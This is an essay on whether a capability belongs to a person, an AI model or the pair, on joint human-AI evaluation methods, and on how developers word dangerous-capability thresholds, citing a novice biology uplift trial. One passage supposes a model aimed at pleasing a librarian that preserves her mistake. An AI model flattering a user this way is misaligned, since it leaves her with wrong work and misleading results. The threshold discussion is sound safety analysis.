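Smart and colleagues think a bigger difficulty is that the model doesn't start the search. Otto decides to open his notebook, but the app searches Clark's works before the model receives the question. They ask why the app should count as part of the model's extended processing, when we could just as well count the model as part of the app's. They conclude that Digital Andy isn't an extended system, though they add in a footnote that they disagree about how much this matters. Newer systems avoid the difficulty because the model can start the search.

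If what matters is who starts the search, a person who delegates work to a model can end up in the role of the notebook. Suppose the model works on the catalogues overnight, finds a collection it can't identify, and messages the librarian to ask whether it was a gift. She remembers that it was and replies. The model started the search, and she supplied a stored fact.

The parity principle doesn't require a human being to be at the centre, so a defender of extended cognition can't dismiss this result just because it is strange. But starting the search is probably the wrong test, because a good assistant may bring a file before anyone asks for it. Smart and colleagues allow for this in the case of George, who looks things up for Otto. They think Otto could still have the beliefs if George responds to his requests or anticipates his needs, because attributing the beliefs to Otto would help us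 predict and explain what Otto does.

We can apply the same standard to capabilities by asking which attribution would best predict success in other cases. If the model merges the files overnight and sends the librarian one question about a gift, then "the model can merge catalogues when it has access to the facts about gifts" predicts more than any claim about this librarian, because anyone who knew about the gift could have answered.

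### What it would be for a pair to try

The strongest case that a capability belongs to the pair begins with ordinary joint abilities. For example, when two people carry a sofa down a narrow staircase, neither could do it alone, and each has to keep adjusting to what the other does. We say that *they* can get the sofa down, and we don't need a theory of group minds to understand this.

Lewis gives a more general reason to allow abilities of this kind. He considers a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he came across it. We can say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to the disc, or that the system made up of both is disposed to produce the sensation when its parts come together. In a simple case, he says, "it does not matter which we say". If the librarian's case is simple in this way, "the model can do it with her help", "she can do it using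 the model" and "the pair can do it" might all be true.

It does matter when bringing the parts together changes one of them. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as it was tested. The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which people with a chatbot almost stopped saying "I don't know", suggest an example. Suppose the librarian checks everything carefully, but stops whenever she uses a model. Her carefulness is then finkish with respect to the model. The model would still work well with a careful librarian, but she is never careful while using it.

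The librarian and the model would do badly together, even though separate tests would show a careful librarian and a good model. Working together could also improve what they do, as when seeing the first catalogue made the librarian state a rule she had never needed to state before. We couldn't have predicted either effect from separate tests.

On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, however, a pair has a capability only if its output is sometimes best explained as directed at the task. This is harder to show than that the output is good. The obvious rival explanation is that the librarian is trying to merge the catalogues and is using the model to do it. If we can predict from her aims alone how the result would change with the circumstances, we have no reason to attribute a further aim to the pair.

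The model's contribution might also be directed at something else, such as satisfying the librarian. She is usually satisfied when the catalogue is right, so we usually can't tell which of the two the contribution is directed at. We can tell when she misremembers a gift, because a model directed at a correct catalogue will compare what she says with the ledger or ask her about it, while one directed at her approval will write a program that preserves her mistake.

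We would have better evidence that the pair is trying if each made up for the other's lapses. In the experiment that secretly deletes the donor rule, the librarian might notice and restore it. In other sessions, the experimenter could remove a page from the ledger before she copies it and see whether the model flags the gap. If the catalogue comes out right both times despite these lapses, we could reasonably say that the pair was trying, without assuming that the pair has a mind or that the model has intentions.

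That afternoon, the librarian found both mistakes, and the model only did what she asked. So there is much better evidence that *she* was trying to produce the right catalogue than that the pair was. The case for the pair would have been stronger if the model had generated a question about unusual gifts before writing any code, even if the final catalogue had been the same.

### Taking the model away

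Another way to find out whose capability it is is to let people work with a model for a while, take the model away, and test them alone. If they do as well as they did with the model, they have learned the capability and it is now theirs. If they do only as well as they did before they used the model, they had the capability only while they had access to it. They could also do worse than they did at the start, in which case using the model has made them lose some skill.

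*Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, the abstract of an April 2026 talk, warns of the last outcome. It predicts that AI will become part of students' extended thinking and feel as natural to use as their own memory. Students will then have less reason to develop their own memory and reasoning, which may get worse. The abstract cites the philosopher Duncan Pritchard for the view that an extended process can't take over the character traits that make up a person's intellectual virtues. If so, a student could think partly with a model while her intellectual character remained entirely her own.

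The distinction fits the librarian's case quite well. The model could compare every catalogue entry with the ledger and even remind her to look at the results, but whether she cares enough to look is still up to her. That care is something she contributes that the model doesn't replace, though it doesn't make the whole capability hers.

Taking the model away is a poor way to decide between the three answers, though. If the librarian fails without it, we learn only that she can't merge the catalogues alone, which was not in dispute. Extended and embedded cognition both predict that she will do worse. She would also lose access to the capability whether it belonged to the pair or to the model, because the model is part of the pair.

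Replacing one of the two would be more informative. If the librarian does well with any model of similar quality, while other people struggle with the model she used, the capability is hers. If almost anyone does well with that model, the capability is the model's. If replacing either one makes the results much worse, and reuniting the original two restores them, we have good reason to attribute the capability to the pair. Each new pair also needs some time to adjust, just as the champion might play badly for the first few minutes with an unfamiliar racket.

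A person's loss of skill is still evidence about how the pair will perform later. The librarian found the missing reprint because she remembered the book and knew the rule about donors. If she relies on the model's stored notes for ten years, she may forget both. She and the model would then lose their ability to find that kind of mistake, even though the model had not become worse.

### Who can merge the catalogues?

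In lookup, the capability is the librarian's. She merges the catalogues in a spreadsheet and would do just as well if she got the fact about ISBNs from a reference book. The model has the much smaller capability of answering questions about ISBNs, and the pair has no capability beyond these two.

In dialogue, the capability is the model's if the task is only to follow written rules, because the librarian is one of several people who could have supplied those rules. The afternoon's actual task is a harder case, because it had no written rules and neither the librarian nor the model could do it alone.

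We can divide the credit by distinguishing general from specific abilities. The pair had the specific ability that afternoon, provided they would also have succeeded with similar catalogues. The librarian has the general ability to start a conversation with a suitable model and bring it to a good result. She had that ability before the afternoon and will keep it after she closes the window. So for most purposes, when describing a single afternoon, it is more useful to say "she can do it using the model" than to say the pair can do it. If they worked together for three years, and the model stored hundreds of decisions she no longer remembered, replacing either one would do more damage, and the claim about the pair would become more useful.

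In delegation, the capability belongs to the model and its harness. The librarian's page of instructions states the task, and if it includes the donor rule and the ledger, the model doesn't need her again. She can *get* the catalogues merged, just as anyone can by hiring a competent contractor. If her page leaves out the donors and the model doesn't ask, neither of them can produce the right catalogue that night, although the model could have done it with one more paragraph of instructions.

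## How to evaluate a person and a model together

An evaluator can test the librarian and her model together without first deciding whose capability produced the catalogue. Two groups of researchers have argued for making such tests common, and neither argument depends on a theory of extended minds.

### Two proposals

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks jointly, as the mixed chess teams did. Their project page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, lists what the designer of such a test has to specify: who takes part and what training they may have, what the person and the model can see and do, and how to score the result. The lab summarises a model's results with the kind of formula economists use for factories:

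> Y = f(K, L)

Here K is the amount of text or computing the model may use, L is the number of minutes the person may spend, and Y is the pair's score. If K is zero, the formula gives the person's score alone, and if L is zero, it gives the model's. The evaluator can also report how much extra time from the person raises the score. If the librarian and the model merge 90 per cent of the duplicates correctly in one hour and 96 per cent in two, the second hour adds 6 percentage points.

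Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, make a similar proposal, with three tiers of tests:

1. Tests of the model alone screen for basic capabilities. They are fast and cheap.
2. Tests with stand-ins for people, such as simulated users, let developers try out designs for collaboration.
3. Tests with real people come when a system is close to deployment, or when researchers need a baseline for a new field.

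They also propose three groups of measurements.

| Group | What evaluators would measure |
|---|---|
| Team task performance | Quality of the results, time and resources used, stability across conditions, novelty of solutions |
| Outcomes for the person | User experience, learning, mental effort, appropriate reliance on the AI, sense of control |
| Collaborative fluency | Effort spent on communication, shared understanding, responsiveness to the partner, recovery from mistakes |

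Only the first group measures what the pair can do. The others may help explain a result or matter for their own sake, but the librarian could enjoy her afternoon and learn a lot while producing a bad catalogue.

The reasons for both proposals are economic and social. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, had already argued that technologists, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to automate work and too little to augment the people doing it. Kulveit and colleagues add that benchmarks steer research, so if developers compete on tests that models take alone, they will tend to build systems that replace people, which may lower wages and increase inequality. Models also get little credit on such tests for asking a clarifying question or expressing uncertainty. Haupt and Brynjolfsson expect joint tests to be harder and more realistic, and to show directly whether a system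 is helpful and whether people can interpret it.

All of this could be true even if thinking happens only in the head. Doctors test a drug in patients to learn what it does in patients, without inferring that the drug and the patient form a single organism. Luo and colleagues appeal to distributed cognition, but they could have run the same experiment and reported the same scores without it.

Joint tests are less certain to have the economic effect their supporters want. A developer can raise the joint score by building a model that does the whole job while the person watches. To tell whether a system augments people, evaluators need to compare the joint score with the model's score when it works alone, or ask what the person's time adds. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's formula allows for both, but a leaderboard that showed only joint scores would reward replacing people almost as much as current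 leaderboards do.

### Person effects, model effects and fit

Suppose several people each work with several models, and an evaluator scores every combination on the same kind of task. We can write each score as a sum:

> score = overall mean + person effect + model effect + person-by-model effect + error

The person effect is how far someone's average over all the models lies above or below the overall mean. The model effect is how far a model's average over all the people lies above or below that mean. If only these two effects and luck mattered, we could use them to predict how well each person would do with each model. The person-by-model effect is the part of the departure from this prediction that persists when the same person and model try more tasks. The error is the part that doesn't persist, such as the benefit of getting an easy pair of catalogues.

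Suppose P and Q are two librarians, A and B are two models, and, for simplicity, there is no error. The numbers are percentages of tasks solved.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Person P | 50 | 70 |
| Person Q | 60 | 80 |

The overall mean is 65. P averages 60 and Q averages 70, so their effects are −5 and +5. A averages 55 and B averages 75, so the models' effects are −10 and +10. Each pair's score is the overall mean plus the person's effect and the model's effect. P with A, for example, scores 65 − 5 − 10 = 50. All four person-by-model effects are therefore zero, and each person scores 20 points higher with B than with A.

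Now suppose P's scores stay the same but Q's are different.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Person P | 50 | 70 |
| Person Q | 75 | 60 |

B still looks slightly better, averaging 65 against A's 62.5. But P scores 20 points higher with B, and Q scores 15 points higher with A. The overall mean is 63.75, and the effects are −3.75 for P and −1.25 for A, so we would expect P to score 58.75 with A. P scores 50, and the difference of −8.75 is the person-by-model effect. It is also −8.75 for Q with B, and it is +8.75 for the other two pairs.

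In this case no ranking of A and B holds for every user, and a ranking by average depends on who the users are. If a share *p* of them are like P and the rest are like Q, A averages 75 − 25*p* and B averages 60 + 10*p*. B ranks higher only when *p* is greater than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A leaderboard that put B first would therefore be a good guide for a library only if enough of its staff were like P.

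A person-by-model effect doesn't always change the order of the models. If Q scored 60 with A and 65 with B, B would help P more than it would help Q, but both should still choose B. The order reverses only when the effect is large compared with the average difference between the models.

These tables also show that replacing one partner is not enough to determine whose capability it is. In the first table, Q and B score 80, and replacing either of them lowers the score, but only because P and A do worse with everyone. The second table gives better evidence for crediting a pair, because Q's score falls from 75 to 60 when Q switches from A to B, even though B has the higher average. A pair deserves credit only if its score is higher than we would expect from the two partners' separate averages.

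This differs from synergy, where the pair beats the better of its members working alone. If P, Q, A and B all scored 45 alone, every pair in the first table would show synergy without any person-by-model effect. If both models scored 90 alone, no pair in the second table would show synergy, despite the large person-by-model effects.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, use "synergy" in another sense, closer to the person-by-model effect. They ask how much we can learn about an outcome from each part separately and how much only from the parts together. Suppose we have to guess whether a score in the second table is above 65. Knowing only the person (P or Q) or only the model (A or B) doesn't help, because each has one high score and one low one. If we know both, we know the answer, so all of the information is what they call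 synergistic. In the first table, knowing the model is enough. They regard splitting up the variation in scores, as we have done here, as one of several partial measures of synergistic information.

### Do scores for the model alone predict scores for the pair?

If an evaluator could predict joint scores from tests of the model alone, testing pairs would be mostly a waste of money. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) checked this with 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. In the main study, 650 online workers answered some questions alone and others after chatting with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024. Half of the workers tried each chat question by themselves before they could use the model.

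The usual test has a model reply with a single letter. Its scores differed from the joint scores of person and model by 21 percentage points on average. When Chang and colleagues gave the model the whole question and let it answer freely, the average difference was 10 points. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points on this free-answer test, but by only 9 points when people used the models, or 5 if they had first tried the question alone.

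People tended to lower the performance of the stronger model, GPT-4o. Among questions with enough data, people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57 per cent and better on 15 per cent. People with Llama did worse than Llama alone on 39 per cent and better on 44 per cent.

The scores matched even less well on individual questions, where the correlation between the model's accuracy and the pair's was about 0.45 (1 would be a perfect match). Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if adding a person had changed nothing. When they used both the person's and the model's solo scores to predict the joint score, the correlation rose to only 0.55 or 0.63, depending on whether people had tried the question first. So even testing both the person and the model separately doesn't reliably predict how they will do together.

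Many of the failures began with the person's message. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person gave a wrong answer, although GPT-4o would have answered the original question correctly every time. The model had given the right answer in only 36 per cent of them. In the rest it had given a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the person had asked a related question or left something out. They used another copy of GPT-4o to classify the conversations, so this figure may contain some error.

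*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap in a trial led from Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home. The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, had to name medical conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024, or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

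When the models received the full scenarios, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, while people using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent. The models chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent of cases, and people using them did so in less than 44.2 per cent. People without a language model chose the right course of action about as often as people using one, and they were significantly better at naming relevant conditions.

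Information got lost in both directions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out some of what the model needed. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, depending on the model, but participants often didn't include it in their answers. On average a model suggested 2.2 conditions, about a third of them right, and participants weren't much better than chance at picking the right ones.

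The model had an easier task when it was tested alone, so we can't conclude from its score that the participants wasted a capable model. A doctor had already decided which symptoms mattered and written them down, whereas a participant had to work out what to tell the model. The librarian did this when she realised that she had to explain the rule about donors. The score of 94.9 per cent is relevant if the model will receive scenarios from doctors, but it is weak evidence of how well the model will perform with patients.

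Medical exam questions were no better as a guide. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions that matched the conditions in their scenarios, and the models' scores on them were largely unrelated to how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while people using it scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario.

Both studies show that a model's own score can be far from the score people get with it. They show less about how models rank, because one compared only two models and the other three. In ChatBench, the model that scored better alone also gave people better results on average. In the Oxford trial, people got similar results with all three models. A study with twenty models might find that solo scores rank them in roughly the right order for users, even if they don't predict the scores users get.

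### How people adapt to a model

The online experiments in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* show why a person's contribution may change from one model to the next. They used OpenAI's image generators DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. In December 2023, participants made at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture as closely as possible. In the summer of 2025, other participants designed a logo from a short description.

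People using DALL-E 3 made closer copies than people using DALL-E 2. To separate the model's share of the improvement from the users', the researchers ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, which produced only 51 per cent of the improvement. People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer on average, and the difference grew as they gained experience. For the logos, better prompts accounted for only about 7 per cent of the improvement.

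The researchers also ran the DALL-E 3 prompts for copying pictures on DALL-E 2, and found no benefit. The longer prompts helped only with a model that could use the extra detail, which is a prompt-by-model effect in our equation. This suggests that a librarian who has spent months with one model may have learned habits that won't help her with another. However, using an image generator is very different from dialogue. These generators also had no memory of earlier attempts, so the person had to do all the adapting.

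### A separate ability to work with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, ask whether being good at solving problems is the same as being good at solving them with a model. They use item response theory, a method that test designers developed to measure ability and difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest form:

> log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

If someone's ability equals a question's difficulty, she has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. If her ability is one unit higher, her chance is about 73 per cent. Because ability and difficulty are on the same scale, we can compare people who have answered different questions. Riedl and Weidmann extend the idea by giving each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI.

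Riedl and Weidmann used data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. They report that GPT-4o improved people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. They call this synergy, but this report calls it augmentation because the comparison is with people working alone. People who did well alone also did best with AI, but people with lower ability gained the most.

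They conclude that working well with a model is a distinct ability from working well alone. People who were better at working out what others know and adapting to it did better with a model, but not alone. The quality of the model's replies also varied with how much attention the same person paid to its perspective from moment to moment. This fits the Oxford trial, where people often left out information the model needed.

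If the result holds up, an evaluator can't use an ordinary test of knowledge or reasoning to choose typical users. Two librarians with the same score might do very differently with a model. But a general ability to work with AI is still a *person* effect, since someone who has it may do well with every model. It is better evidence that the librarian can merge the catalogues using a model than that she and one particular model have that capability together.

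Item response theory also needs care when the sample is small. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study when such methods support claims about AI benchmarks and when they risk distorting them. One of their concerns is small sets of models. Riedl and Weidmann had many people but only two models, so we can learn much more from their data about how people differ than about how models do.

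### How large is the person-by-model effect?

Nobody seems to know whether the better model depends on the person. ChatBench, the Oxford trial and the prompt experiments gave each person only one model. This is a reasonable way to compare models, because random assignment makes the groups similar on average. But it can't show that person P does better with model B while person Q does better with model A, because neither person used both.

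Researchers can partly detect which people work better with which models by measuring traits such as expertise beforehand. If beginners did better with one model and experts with another, testing the two groups separately would show it. This works only for differences that researchers thought to measure, so it would miss a mismatch between one librarian's habits and one model's way of answering.

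The experiment by Luo and colleagues also used only one model, so it can't show whether some of the programmers would have been better off with another.

The effect could well be small. Developers train many chat models to respond helpfully to a wide range of people, and anyone who writes clear messages might do well with all of them. But Kulveit and colleagues cite a finding by Gagan Bansal and others that the most accurate AI is not always the best teammate, because people may struggle to predict when a complex model will be right. If people differ in which models they can predict, the effect could be large enough to change the ranking.

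### What a sound test needs

To tell what each partner contributes, an evaluator has to test the person alone, the model alone, and the two together, on comparable tasks with the same scoring. Uplift studies usually don't test the model alone, and ordinary benchmarks test only the model. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the freelance marketplace Upwork, shows one way to keep the scoring consistent. Freelancers break each job into 5 to 20 requirements, and expert graders score the work against the same requirements whether an AI system did it alone or with a person.

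An evaluation also has to define "the person alone". Bean and colleagues let their comparison group search the internet, as people at home would. If they had not allowed this, the language models might have looked more useful. A library deciding whether to buy access to a model should compare it with the spreadsheets and reference books its staff already have.

To measure the person-by-model effect, evaluators should have each person work with at least two models and each pair attempt many tasks. A pair that would solve 65 per cent of tasks in the long run will typically score about 11 points above or below that on a set of twenty, which is more than the 8.75 points in our second table. On a hundred tasks, the typical error is about 5 points. Estimating how large such effects are across many pairs takes fewer tasks per pair than establishing that one particular pair has a special capability.

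People can't solve the same problem again as if they had never seen it, so each condition needs different tasks. Luo and colleagues rotated the problems so that each one appeared equally often with and without AI, and different people solved it each time. They also varied the order and spread the work over two sessions a day apart. Order matters even more with several models, because what someone learns from using one may help or hurt her performance with the next.

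People also need time to practise. Testing someone with an unfamiliar model measures a first encounter, which may be right for a medical chatbot that most people will open once, in an emergency, but would be wrong for the librarian, who will use the model every week. During practice, people should also find out whether their answers were right, since such feedback seemed to raise synergy in the studies that *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined.

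The evaluation also has to use the same interface that people use in practice. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) states in its title that a score obtained through a model's programming interface does not reliably hold in a chat window.

Finally, the evaluator has to choose participants from the population that will use the system, and say which population that is. Bean and colleagues matched the demographics of each group to those of the UK adult population. Luo and colleagues, whose participants were all East Asian students or recent graduates, warn against assuming that professionals would get the same results. Kulveit and colleagues think skill at working with AI is an especially important difference between people, and recommend finding a way to measure it early on.

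A good result might read: "After two weeks of practice with this model, public library cataloguers correctly merged 85 per cent of duplicates in an afternoon, compared with 60 per cent when they used their usual tools and 70 per cent when the model worked on its own from the library's written instructions." A single number on a leaderboard leaves out who the users were, so if the person-by-model effect is large, readers can't tell whether the number applies to them.

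### Is it worth the cost?

Testing people takes longer than running a benchmark, and researchers may need approval from an ethics board. Kulveit and colleagues reply that developers don't need to test people with every version of a model. They suggest that laboratories share equipment and recruit people through commercial services like those that already supply participants for clinical trials.

Paying participants can be quite cheap. Chang and colleagues paid people five dollars each plus ten cents per correct answer, so paying the 650 people in their main study cost less than $5,000, not counting fees and the researchers' time. Luo and colleagues needed expert programmers for up to an hour per problem, which is harder to arrange. Testing a librarian and a model over several months would be harder still, and the provider might have replaced the model by the end.

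It therefore makes sense to test people and models together only when the result could change a decision. If model B scores 40 points higher than model A when each is tested alone, and both cost the same, a library could probably buy B without testing pairs. If the gap is 5 points, how people use the models could easily matter more. Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with software, where success is easier to judge. People would work on real problems from public code projects, either by themselves, with an AI system in real time, or by handing it work and reviewing the results later. The system would also work on the problems alone. The researchers would test people's unaided skill before and after to see whether they had learned anything.

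### Can a model stand in for the user?

It would be much cheaper to have one language model play the user while another plays the assistant. In ChatBench, Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question and told it to behave like a person asking a chatbot for help. At first it was too competent and didn't make the mistakes people make. They then trained it on real conversations covering 60 per cent of the questions and tested it on the rest.

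| How they predicted people's accuracy | Correlation, people with GPT-4o | Correlation, people with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own free answers | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training the simulated user helped a lot. Before training, it was a worse guide than no user. After training, it was clearly better than no user for GPT-4o, but only slightly better for Llama. The test used new questions with the same two assistants, so it doesn't show that the simulation would work for a new model, where a developer would most want to use it.

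Bean and colleagues also repeated their medical trial with simulated patients. The simulated patients did better than real people and varied less, and their results were only weakly related to those of real people. Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion, bias and the variety of real people, and would use them only for early screening.

The most serious problem with using a simulated user to evaluate pairs is that people differ. One simulated user gives us one row of the table, perhaps an average of P and Q. In our second table, that user would score 62.5 with A and 65 with B, and we would not discover that the two librarians should choose different models. A useful simulation would have to imitate many different people, and researchers could check it only by first observing those people with several models.

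### When the model works alone

As models become able to do more work without supervision, tests of the model alone might seem sufficient, and for some tasks they will be. Kulveit and colleagues agree that a self-driving car needs thorough testing by itself, even though it shares the road with human drivers and people monitor it.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson's formula lets us measure this. If more of the person's time makes no difference to the result, the model's score and the joint score will be the same, and testing the model alone, which is cheaper, is enough. If more of her time makes the result worse, perhaps because she overrules good answers, the two scores will differ and users will need to know. So evaluators have to run at least some joint tests before they can rely on testing the model alone.

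When a person delegates a task, she also contributes by saying what she wants. A benchmark usually supplies a complete description of the task, often written by an expert, but the librarian's page of instructions may not mention the donors. This can make a large difference. In the Oxford trial, the models succeeded far more often when given doctors' descriptions than people did when using the models.

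Evaluators can test this part of delegation with fairly little work. They could ask a hundred librarians to write instructions for the same two catalogues, then run each set of instructions on every model. No one would have to do the job twice, and every model would be tested on the same sample of users. The results would show which models handle incomplete instructions best and whether different writers do better with different models. If a model stops to ask a question, the librarians would have to be available to answer while it works, or have left notes about their rules.

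## Which bearer a safety threshold should name

Several AI developers have promised extra precautions once their models reach certain levels of dangerous capability, which they call capability thresholds. Who has to be tested depends on whose capability the threshold describes. A developer can test the model alone if the threshold describes the model's capability, but somebody has to test people too if it describes what a person can do using the model, or what the pair can do.

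### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each kind of danger. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI explains that thresholds describe what a system might "help someone do" or "do on its own". So the framework combines two of the three ability sentences, and its clauses divide roughly like this:

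| Danger and level | What has to be true | Ability sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | The person can do it using the model |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a new threat | The person can do it using the model |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical (alternative) | Connected to tools and equipment, the model does all the work without human intervention | The model can do it |
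| Cybersecurity, High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them | The model can do it |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | With tools, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The model can do it |
| Self-improvement, High | The model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The researchers can do it using the model |

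None of these clauses is about a pair. The clauses about people describe a kind of person who might use the model, such as a novice, rather than one person working with one model.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI seems to have still been using the 2025 wording in November, because The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* explains GPT-6 Cyber's Critical rating in almost the same terms.

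A threshold's wording can change even when the danger is the same. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) publicly summarises the company's safety measures under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its middle tier for cyberattacks repeats the High clause about automation, which mentioned no user, but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". An evaluator would now have to find out what a small organisation can do with and without the model, as well as what the model can automate.

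Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction on new kinds of weapon. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic now separates known chemical and biological weapons from new ones. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for new ones "to better track the threat model of concern". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, says the threshold changed from significantly helping threat actors to functionally substituting for scarce human expertise. He objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and rests on the assumption that a shortage of top specialists is the only obstacle that counts.

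The revision also shifts the threshold from what people can do with a model's help to whether the model can replace a specialist. Suppose a competent team and a model can together do something that neither could do alone, although the model couldn't replace any leading expert. The old wording covers this case, but the new wording may not. This gap doesn't matter much if a shortage of experts is what stops such teams, but thezvi disputes that the shortage is what stops them.

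The difference may already have affected a decision. Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* concludes that the related model Mythos 5 doesn't cross the threshold for new weapons. It adds that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Under the old wording, at least as thezvi summarises it, that uplift seems enough to cross the threshold.

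### What a threshold about people needs as evidence

Kulveit and colleagues describe tests for dangerous uses of AI as "in essence" evaluations of a team of human and AI. This description fits the clause about novices well, but not the clauses about models that work without human intervention. Carro and colleagues don't classify tests of how much a model helps novices as capability evaluations, although some capability thresholds depend on such tests.

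Suppose a library adopted a harmless version of OpenAI's clause: the model gives anyone with basic library training meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, enabling them to merge two catalogues. An evaluator would have to settle three things before testing this.

The test needs a reference user. "Basic library training" could mean a student in her first month or a cataloguer who retired ten years ago, and the model might help one much more than the other.

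The threshold also needs a baseline. A fixed year, such as 2021, has an advantage over "whatever people can use now", because a developer who compared each model only with the previous one might find a small gain every time and miss that the gains had added up to a large one. But nobody can fully recreate the conditions of 2021, because websites have changed and most volunteers have already used chatbots.

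Finally, the evaluator needs to decide how to measure the gain and how large it must be to count as meaningful. A rise in the success rate from 2 to 4 per cent doubles it, while a rise from 40 to 60 per cent increases it by only half, but the second means twenty more people in a hundred succeed and the first only two. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's clause leaves it unclear whether a model has to enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them.

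The size of the gain matters because a safety threshold can concern how much a model helps, even when no one succeeds reliably enough to have a capability. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. She still can't do the task with the model in any ordinary sense, and neither can the pair. But if ten thousand novices try, about a hundred will succeed instead of ten. A regulator who worries about the number of successes therefore has good reason to act before any person, model or pair has the capability.

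### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work this evidence takes. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet with language models blocked or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that stand in for some of the skills needed to produce a virus. The staff who scored the results didn't know who had used a model.

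The main question, fixed in advance, was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample.

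Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results for all the tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely, though the researchers estimated the probability of some benefit at about 85 per cent. When they divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without them on 21 of the steps.

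The trial was also too small for the success rates that Hong and colleagues observed. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent of people with models and 12 per cent of people without them to complete the core tasks. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its failure to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none.

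The trial doesn't settle whether models met OpenAI's clause about novices. Its comparison group had something like the tools of 2021, but with the websites of 2025. Its participants may also have been less prepared than people with "a basic relevant technical background", since about a fifth studied humanities or other subjects outside science and engineering. The larger problem is that OpenAI doesn't put a number on "meaningful". If it meant tripling a novice's chance of success on a typical task, the interval would suggest that the models of mid-2025 fell short for people like these, but if it meant raising the chance by half, the result would be inconclusive.

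### What the trial shows about practised users

Someone planning harm might spend a year learning to work with one model. The trial's participants had four hours of training in using language models before they started, but they weren't beginners by the end. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all, and those with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day.

The trial gives little sign that practice made much difference. People who used the models more didn't do significantly better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this, and people with more prior experience of language models didn't clearly gain more from them. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think they were getting less help from them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

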